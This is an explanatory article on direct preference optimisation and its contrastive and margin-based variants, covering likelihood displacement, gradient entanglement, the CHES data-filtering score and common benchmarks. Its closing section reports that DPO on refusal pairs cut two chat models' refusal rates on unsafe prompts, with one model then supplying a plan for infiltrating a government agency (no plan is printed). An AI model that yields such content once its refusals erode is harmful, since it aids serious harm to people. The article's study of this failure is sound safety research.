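# Contrastive and Margin-Based Fixes for Direct Preference Optimisation

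## Learning from preference pairs and the loss that the fixes modify

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label from a human or an AI judge indicating which answer is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. Its loss uses only the probabilities that the language model and a frozen copy of it, the reference model, assign to the two answers.

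Because the loss depends on a difference between two answers, it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. It can also fall while the rejected answer remains more probable than the preferred one. Researchers have modified the loss to fix these problems. Some versions add a term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. Others drop the reference model or require a minimum gap between the answers, and several combine these changes.

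DPO is still widely used. *WildTrace* (2026) describes current post-training recipes as combinations of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with DPO typically coming after the fine-tuning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training when a program can check the answer, as in much reasoning and agent work. The choice of preference loss therefore matters most for open-ended answers, whose quality somebody has to judge.

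### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. On a log scale the product becomes a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $|y|$ is its number of tokens. No term in the sum is positive, so longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities. The logarithms are natural, so when a log-probability falls by 5, the answer becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times less likely.

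In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good answers as demonstrations and train the model to imitate them by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. But Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert one. A comparison also gives information about what to avoid.

To get a training signal out of comparisons, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r^*$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference in reward:

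$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response whose reward is 1.7 higher has about an 85% chance. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list two ways in which real preferences violate the model's assumptions. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also disagree with one another, which a single reward function cannot represent. DPO has both weaknesses, as does any fix that keeps the same logistic comparison.

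RLHF first fits a reward model $r$ by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. It then trains the language model on the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. A larger $\beta$ penalises this movement more heavily. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and because the language model may otherwise collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

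### How DPO removes the reward model

The derivation begins with the best possible solution to that objective. Writing out the KL divergence as an average and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each prompt, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward can now move inside the logarithm, since $r/\beta=\log\exp(r/\beta)$. This leaves $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ in the denominator, which is not yet a probability distribution because it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all possible answers, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, gives one:

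$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimal model is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

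Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because the sum runs over every answer that the model could write. DPO avoids the problem by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences in terms of the optimal model and the reference model alone. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the optimal one and maximising the likelihood of the labels yields the DPO loss:

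$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The average is over the preference pairs in the data. The score $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of an answer, and the reward gap is the difference between the two answers' scores. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

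The algebra is exact, but it assumes that the model can represent every possible distribution over answers. The closed-form optimum exists only under this assumption, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out, and a network with finitely many parameters can represent only some of these distributions. A bigger network does not necessarily fix the mismatch, according to *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). RLHF applies the KL penalty at every training step, whereas in DPO the penalty holds only at the optimum, as Raheja and Pochhi stress, and nothing enforces it before training reaches that point.

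### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each gradient descent step pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with equal weight. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) brings together several studies that interpret these two parts as weighted SFT and a negative learning signal.

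The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ sets the strength of both pushes. It is near 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected answer, one half when they are equal, and close to 0 once the preferred answer is well ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found evidence that this matters when they tried an "unlikelihood" loss, which raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ without the factor. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over, which they attributed to lowering probabilities without limit. DPO's factor works against this, but it depends only on the reward gap, not on whether the preferred answer has itself become more or less likely.

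An invented pair makes this concrete. Suppose the preferred answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one 25, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −38 | −2 |
| Log-probability after training | −45 | −60 | 15 |
| Change | −5 | −22 | 17 |
| Implicit reward | −0.5 | −2.2 | 1.7 |

Training starts from the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero at first and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. After training, the reward gap is 1.7 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.7)=0.168$. The log-probability gap has risen from −2 to 15, so the model now ranks the two answers correctly. However, the preferred answer is about 148 times less likely than before. The loss fell because the rejected answer's probability fell much further.

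A second model that gave the two answers log-probabilities of −35 and −50 would have the same loss, although it would make the preferred answer 148 times *more* likely than the reference does. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the reward differences between all possible answers determine a unique model, because the answers' probabilities must sum to one. But a typical dataset supplies only one comparison per prompt. In the earlier example, both answers became less likely, and the lost probability went to other answers, about which the pair contains no information.

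### A general form for the modified losses

Most proposed repairs keep the skeleton of DPO and change one or two parts. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, wrote down a form that covers DPO and nine related losses. With $\log\pi_w$ and $\log\pi_l$ as short names for the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, it is

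$$\ell(\theta)=-\Big(m\big(h_w(\log\pi_w)-h_l(\log\pi_l)\big)+\Lambda(\log\pi_w)\Big)$$

The functions $h_w$ and $h_l$ turn each log-probability into a score, $m$ turns the difference in scores into a quantity to maximise, and $\Lambda$ is an optional extra term that depends only on the preferred answer. For DPO, $h_w$ and $h_l$ both multiply by $\beta$, $\Lambda$ is absent, and $m(a)=\log\sigma(a-\beta c_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-probability gap, −2 in the example. The reference model therefore affects the loss on a pair only through the constant $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

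Differentiating the general form gives a step with two weights,

$$d_w=m'(\cdot)\,h_w'(\log\pi_w)+\Lambda'(\log\pi_w),\qquad d_l=m'(\cdot)\,h_l'(\log\pi_l)$$

where $d_w$ multiplies the push up on the preferred answer and $d_l$ the push down on the rejected one. In DPO the two are always equal. The next table works them out for the invented pair, at the start of training and at its end, for DPO and for two simple changes to it. The likelihood term in the last row is $\Lambda(\log\pi_w)=\lambda\log\pi_w$, which is SFT on the preferred answer with a strength $\lambda$, here set at 0.1 for illustration.

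| Loss | $d_w$ and $d_l$ at the start | $d_w$ and $d_l$ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 and 0.050 | 0.015 and 0.015 |
| DPO without the reference model | 0.055 and 0.055 | 0.018 and 0.018 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 0.150 and 0.050 | 0.115 and 0.015 |

Dropping the reference model has little effect on this pair. It shifts the constant inside $m$, which changes the size of a step but leaves the two pushes equal. The effect can be larger over a whole dataset, because $c_{\mathrm{ref}}$ differs from pair to pair and removing it changes which pairs receive the largest steps. Dropping the reference model also saves the memory and computing time of running a second model.

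The likelihood term, by contrast, changes the balance between the answers, and its effect grows during training. The contrastive weights shrink once the pair is correctly ordered, while $\lambda$ stays constant, so the ratio of $d_w$ to $d_l$ rises from 3 to about 7.5.

Length normalisation, which divides each log-probability by the answer's number of tokens, also changes the balance between the two answers. Yuan and colleagues show that $d_w/d_l$ then equals $|y_l|/|y_w|$, which is 25/20 or 1.25 here. The ratio would be below 1 if the preferred answer were longer than the other.

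Other losses replace $m$. If a hinge replaces the logistic function, the step has full strength until the gap reaches a threshold and is zero beyond it. A squared loss such as identity preference optimisation (IPO) can reverse the step. At $\beta=0.1$, its target is a log-probability gap 5 larger than the reference model's. In the example the gap has grown by 17, so IPO would narrow it, lowering the preferred answer's probability and raising the rejected one's. When $m$ is the identity, the weight on each answer no longer depends on the other answer's probability, and the loss is pointwise rather than pairwise.

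The best-known fixes combine several of these changes. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) removes the reference model and adds a likelihood term. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO; Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) removes the reference model, normalises for length and subtracts a fixed target margin inside $m$. The weights alone do not determine how the probability of either answer changes, because both probabilities depend on the same parameters, so changing one also changes the other.

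### The usual training data and tests

Much of the evidence for and against these losses comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built without human annotators. It has 63,967 prompts from six public collections. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then scored all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The answers average about 305 tokens, many times the length of those in the invented pair.

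Preference training needs pairs of answers. In the common "binarized" version of the data, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes, the answer with the highest overall score out of four becomes the preferred one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. Some rejected answers are therefore nearly as good as the preferred ones and others are far worse, but the binary label doesn't record this difference.

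Another mismatch with the theory is that Rafailov and colleagues' recipe samples both answers from the reference model, whereas the answers in UltraFeedback come from other models. For such data, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers. Meng and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment to address the mismatch, and encouraged others to adopt both. In the "Base" setup, they fine-tune a raw model on UltraChat-200k, a set of conversations, then train it on the UltraFeedback pairs as they are. In the "Instruct" setup, they start with a finished chat model and keep only the UltraFeedback prompts. The model writes five answers to each prompt, a small ranking model called PairRM scores them, and the best and worst form the pair. The Instruct setup is closer to what the DPO derivation assumes, but the chat model's earlier training is not public.

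Researchers mostly test the fixes on three benchmarks of open-ended questions, where an AI judge rates the model's answers. None of these benchmarks measures the probability of the preferred answers in the training data, so their scores do not prove whether a fix has corrected likelihood displacement.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote, and the win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. Longer answers can easily inflate this figure. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the identity of the model, the difference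 in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. This narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The method does not correct for other surface features that can sway a judge, such as lists.

Arena-Hard has fewer prompts than AlpacaEval 2, but harder ones. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo rate 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500, many of them technical. The judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, then compares them again in the opposite order. Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard win rates without length correction, so a loss that makes answers longer may look better on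 Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2.

MT-Bench, the oldest of the three, consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with each other. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases.

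MT-Bench is also the least able of the three benchmarks to tell models apart. Among 20 leading models, Li and colleagues could confidently separate only 22.6% of pairs on MT-Bench, against 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% on Arena-Hard. Models that differ only in their preference loss are likely to be even harder to tell apart. When Meng and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with nine different losses, the MT-Bench scores, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, all lay between 5.4 and 6.0, while the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 9.8% to 21.5%.

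## Why training can make the preferred answer less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, defined likelihood displacement by comparing log-probabilities before and after training. It has occurred on a dataset $\mathcal D$ if training has lowered the preference loss and has also lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal D}\log\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y_w\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal D}\log\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

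Displacement has occurred on a single pair if the preferred answer is less likely after training than before it. An answer that becomes more likely during training and then falls back to its starting probability does not meet this definition. The definition does not depend on the rejected answer. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the preferred answer often stayed more probable than the rejected one while both fell, so displacement is different from ranking the pair wrongly.

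Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the answers that gain the lost probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they are paraphrases of it. They call it catastrophic if those answers are much worse, as when a model trained to prefer "No" over "Never" starts to answer "Yes". The loss can be equally low in both cases because it does not depend on which other answers gain probability.

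The effect is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it and describes it in stronger terms, as a tendency of DPO to drive the probabilities of both answers to zero. The effect can also start late. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, the preferred answer's implicit reward rose early in DPO training and dropped markedly after about 1,000 steps, so a check in the first few hundred steps would have missed it.

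### How a step on one answer moves the other

Yuan and colleagues worked out how the parameters that the two answers share affect a single training step. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and $g_l$ the gradient of the rejected answer's. A DPO step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $C(g_w-g_l)$, where $C$ is $\eta\beta$ times the factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ and is always positive. For a small step, the change in any quantity is roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters. This gives

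$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The squared norms are the intended effects of the loss, pushing the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is a side effect. It is positive when parameter changes that make one answer more likely also make the other more likely. In that case, pushing the rejected answer down also pushes the preferred one down, and pushing the preferred answer up also pushes the rejected one up. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

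Subtracting the second change from the first leaves $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. To first order, then, a DPO step on a pair always widens the log-probability gap, which is all that the loss rewards. The two answers can get there in three ways:

| Size of $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with $\|g_l\|^2$ the larger | Falls | Falls further |
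| Between them, with $\|g_w\|^2$ the larger | Rises further | Rises |

Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the preferred answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by $C(4-5)=-C$ and the rejected answer's by $C(5-9)=-4C$. Both fall, and the gap between them grows by $3C$.

A loss can also weight the two pushes differently, with $d_w$ on the preferred answer and $d_l$ on the rejected one. The changes then become $\eta(4d_w-5d_l)$ and $\eta(5d_w-9d_l)$. The preferred answer rises only if the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is above 1.25, and the rejected answer falls only if it is below 1.8. DPO's ratio is 1, so the preferred answer falls. At 1.5, both answers move in the intended directions. At 3, the initial ratio in the likelihood-term example above, both rise. A loss that raises this ratio can therefore stop the preferred answer from falling,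 but it can also make the rejected answer rise.

In general, when the inner product is positive, the usable range is

$$\frac{\langle g_w,g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2}<\frac{d_w}{d_l}<\frac{\|g_l\|^2}{\langle g_w,g_l\rangle}$$

The upper end of the range is $1/\cos^2$ times the lower end, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the example, the cosine is 5/6 and the upper end is 1.44 times the lower. At a cosine of 0.95 it would be only 1.11 times the lower, so more similar gradients leave less room for error. The position of the range also varies from pair to pair, so a fixed ratio will suit some pairs and not others.

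Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected answer's gradient is often larger than the preferred answer's, which makes the two log-probabilities more likely to fall together than to rise together. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, both log-probabilities tended to fall on held-out pairs, so the decline was not confined to the training examples. They also show a run in which both rose. A joint rise is also a problem if the aim is to stop a model from giving the rejected answers, as in safety training.

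### Shared words and the sentiment experiment

Two answers to the same prompt usually have many words in common, and Yuan and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that these common words can make the preferred answer less likely. In their setting, the answers differ in one word and are identical before and after it. The words before it don't change in probability, because the two answers' effects on them cancel exactly. Training makes the preferred choice of the differing word more likely, but it makes the words after it less likely.

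The preferred answer becomes less likely because the two pushes on each shared word don't quite cancel. Suppose the next shared word has a probability of 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.8 after the rejected one. The push on a word's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so the preferred answer pushes the shared word up by 0.1 and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.2. The net push is downward and recurs at every later shared word, so a longer common ending lowers the preferred answer's probability more. The proof assumes that both answers share the same scores at each position, and that the shared words are at least as probable after the preferred word as after the rejected one. If they were less probable after the preferred word, their probability would rise.

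To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer gave the correct label and the rejected answer the opposite one. They wrote the answers in four formats:

| Format | Preferred answer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive" | The preferred answer rose |
| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment" | It fell |
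| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" | It fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" | Gradients opposed each other at the label and mostly agreed at the shared words |

The cosine between the two answers' gradients followed the same order. It soon turned negative for single tokens and stayed negative. It was positive for the suffix formats, and higher for the longer one.

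The experiment supports the link between overlap and decline, but not the exact threshold. By the first-order formula, the preferred answer should become less likely only when the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues report that the preferred answer became less likely in both suffix formats, even though the inner product did not exceed this threshold in either. They suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose. The formula also covers only one pair at a time, whereas in real training, updates on all the other pairs change the same parameters.

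### How a single token can lose probability

Razin and colleagues found preferred answers losing probability even when each answer was one token long, so shared words cannot be the whole explanation. Their account starts with how a language model computes token probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

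For tractability, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embeddings as parameters that training can move freely. With one pair of single-token answers, the preferred token's log-probability then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_w=k\Big[(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,\|h\|^2+\big\langle W_w-\textstyle\sum_z\pi_zW_z,\;W_w-W_l\big\rangle\Big]$$

where $k$ is positive and $\pi_z$ is the current probability of token $z$. The first part comes from moving the unembeddings and is never negative. The second comes from moving the hidden embedding, and it can be negative. It tends to be lower when the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens point in similar directions, and when probable other tokens align with the difference $W_w-W_l$. Those aligned tokens are also the ones that gain the most.

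An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how training can make an opposite answer the most likely one. Let "No" have the unembedding (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 1), and let the model give them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, (1, 1). Adding half of this vector to the hidden embedding lowers the score of "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 1. After the softmax, "Never" falls to 0.03, "No" falls to 0.41 and "Yes" rises to 0.56. The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 1, which lowers the loss, but the most likely answer is now "Yes". This happens because subtracting the two unembeddings cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining difference happens to point towards "Yes". The simultaneous update to the unembeddings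 would raise "No" again, so the overall result depends on which effect is larger.

Real unembeddings show a similar pattern. Razin and colleagues split $W_w-W_l$ into a component along the preferred token's vector and one perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component was larger in all six combinations of model and token pair they examined. For Gemma-2B with "No" preferred over "Never", its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the parallel component.

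Their training experiment used the Persona dataset, in which each prompt presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it. They first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred tokens. Then they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, repeated this with ten prompts, and discarded runs in which the loss went up at any step.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall of the preferred token | Main gainers during training, besides the preferred token | Preferred token after 100 steps, compared with the start |
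|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", other forms of "no" | No general gain |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" | No general gain |
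| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" | +0.86 |

The largest fall, in which Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, is benign. The probability moved to "yes" and to versions with a space in front, which are separate tokens in the model's vocabulary, so a user would hardly notice. The harmful shifts occurred mostly when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, in line with the theory.

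The falls in the table are also less severe than they look, because Razin and colleagues report the largest drop between any two steps, which need not include the first or the last. In four of the six combinations, the preferred token was more probable after 100 steps than before training. The reported drop was from a peak during training, so there was no displacement by the start-to-end definition. The catastrophic shift could also be brief. With OLMo-1B and "No" preferred over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had most of the probability.

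Still, in this experiment, training on one prompt with one-token answers was enough to sharply lower the preferred answer's probability, so the drop does not require a large dataset or long answers. It does not require the initial fine-tuning either, since Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" still dropped from 0.94 to 0.10 without it.

### Do single-token pairs behave well or not?

Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO on single-token answers raises the preferred token's probability and lowers the rejected token's. This seems to contradict these results, but the theorem assumes that training changes only the model's last layer, so the hidden embedding $h$ is frozen, and that the model starts with its probability spread evenly over $M$ candidate tokens. Under these conditions the inner product of the two gradients is $-\|h\|^2/M$. Because this is negative, raising the preferred token's probability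 helps lower the rejected token's, and vice versa.

The key assumption is that the hidden embedding $h$ is frozen. With $h$ fixed, the second part of Razin and colleagues' formula disappears, leaving only $(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\|h\|^2$, which cannot be negative. They use this to prove that the preferred token never loses probability, whatever the model's initial predictions. The same algebra gives the rejected token a rate of $-(1+\pi_w-\pi_l)\|h\|^2$, so it never gains probability.

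Even predictions simplify the formula, but the two tokens in the pair can move in the right directions without them. Suppose a third token has probability 0.9 and the two tokens in the pair have 0.05 each. The inner product is then positive, at $0.715\|h\|^2$, but it is smaller than both squared norms, which are $1.715\|h\|^2$, so the two tokens still move in the right directions.

The theorems are therefore consistent with each other. With single-token pairs, the preferred answer does not become less likely while the hidden embedding stays fixed, but it can once the embedding moves, as it does in ordinary training. The experiments are consistent too, because this movement does not always make the preferred answer less likely, so GPT-2's success with "Positive" over "Negative" is not a counterexample. Razin and colleagues also looked for the largest drop at any point during training, which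 is easier to find than a decline from start to end.

The same result weakens Ren and Sutherland's 2024 suggestion that pushing down the rejected answer squeezes probability towards whichever token is already most likely, at the preferred answer's expense. They analysed a model with frozen hidden embeddings, but Razin and colleagues show that in such a model the upward push on the preferred token always outweighs the squeeze.

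### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues' analysis adds a comparison between the hidden embeddings of the two answers, one for each position in the text. They condensed it into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred answer and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

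The CHES score has the same form as the first-order formula for the preferred answer, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger drop in the preferred answer's likelihood. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training. The score simplifies the exact formula, in which each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, by setting every coefficient to 1. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, only about 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

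The researchers tested the CHES score on 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback. For each model, they ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset. The higher a subset's score, the worse the change in the preferred answers' likelihood, with no exceptions to this order. Preferred answers became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, and when training with IPO.

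Two simpler measures of similarity failed to identify the training data that makes preferred answers less likely. One was edit distance, the amount of rewriting needed to turn one answer into the other, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement earlier in 2024. The other was the inner product of the two answers' final hidden embeddings. On almost all the subsets selected with these measures, the preferred answers gained probability. Similarity therefore has to be judged by the model's own representations and not by the wording alone. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also describes the connection between similarity and displacement using model-dependent measures.

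However, CHES depends on answer length as well as similarity. Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, and low-scoring pairs often had a longer preferred answer. Razin and colleagues did not test length alone as a predictor, so it may explain part of the score's success on UltraFeedback. For filtering data, they switched to a version that divides each answer's summed embeddings by its number of tokens.

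Whether a pair's preferred answer loses probability also depends on the rest of the dataset. For single-token answers, Razin and colleagues show that a second pair usually lowers the probability of the first pair's preferred token if it lists that token as rejected. Even a second pair made up of entirely different tokens can do this if the model already ranks those tokens correctly when given the first prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studies answers that occur in several comparisons. A DPO step raises the probability of such an answer only if its true win rate is higher than the current model implies, so an answer that wins most of its comparisons can still lose probability if the model implies an even higher win rate.

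### The refusal experiment

To test whether displacement can do practical harm, Razin and colleagues chose a task in which good and bad answers are easy to tell apart. They trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. They took the 450 basic prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, removed 15, and trained on 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts.

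Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. If both answers were of the same kind, PairRM, the ranking model that Meng and colleagues also used, chose the preferred one. The models had already had safety training and refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals on more than 70% of the prompts. Most pairs therefore trained the model to prefer one refusal over another, much like "No" over "Never".

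After one epoch of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The only goal of this training was to make the models refuse, whereas safety training often gives up some refusals for helpfulness. Before training, Gemma twice refused to outline how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but it supplied a plan after training on those two refusals as a pair.

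Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, and then only on pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, so the refusal pairs were not the only cause. Breaking ties at random instead of with the ranking model PairRM made little difference, so the drop was not due to which refusals PairRM ranked higher.

The learning rate may have made the damage worse. Of five rates, Razin and colleagues picked the largest that still reduced the loss over training. It was fifty times the rate they had used on the 512-pair subsets, and they do not report how far refusals would have dropped at a lower rate.

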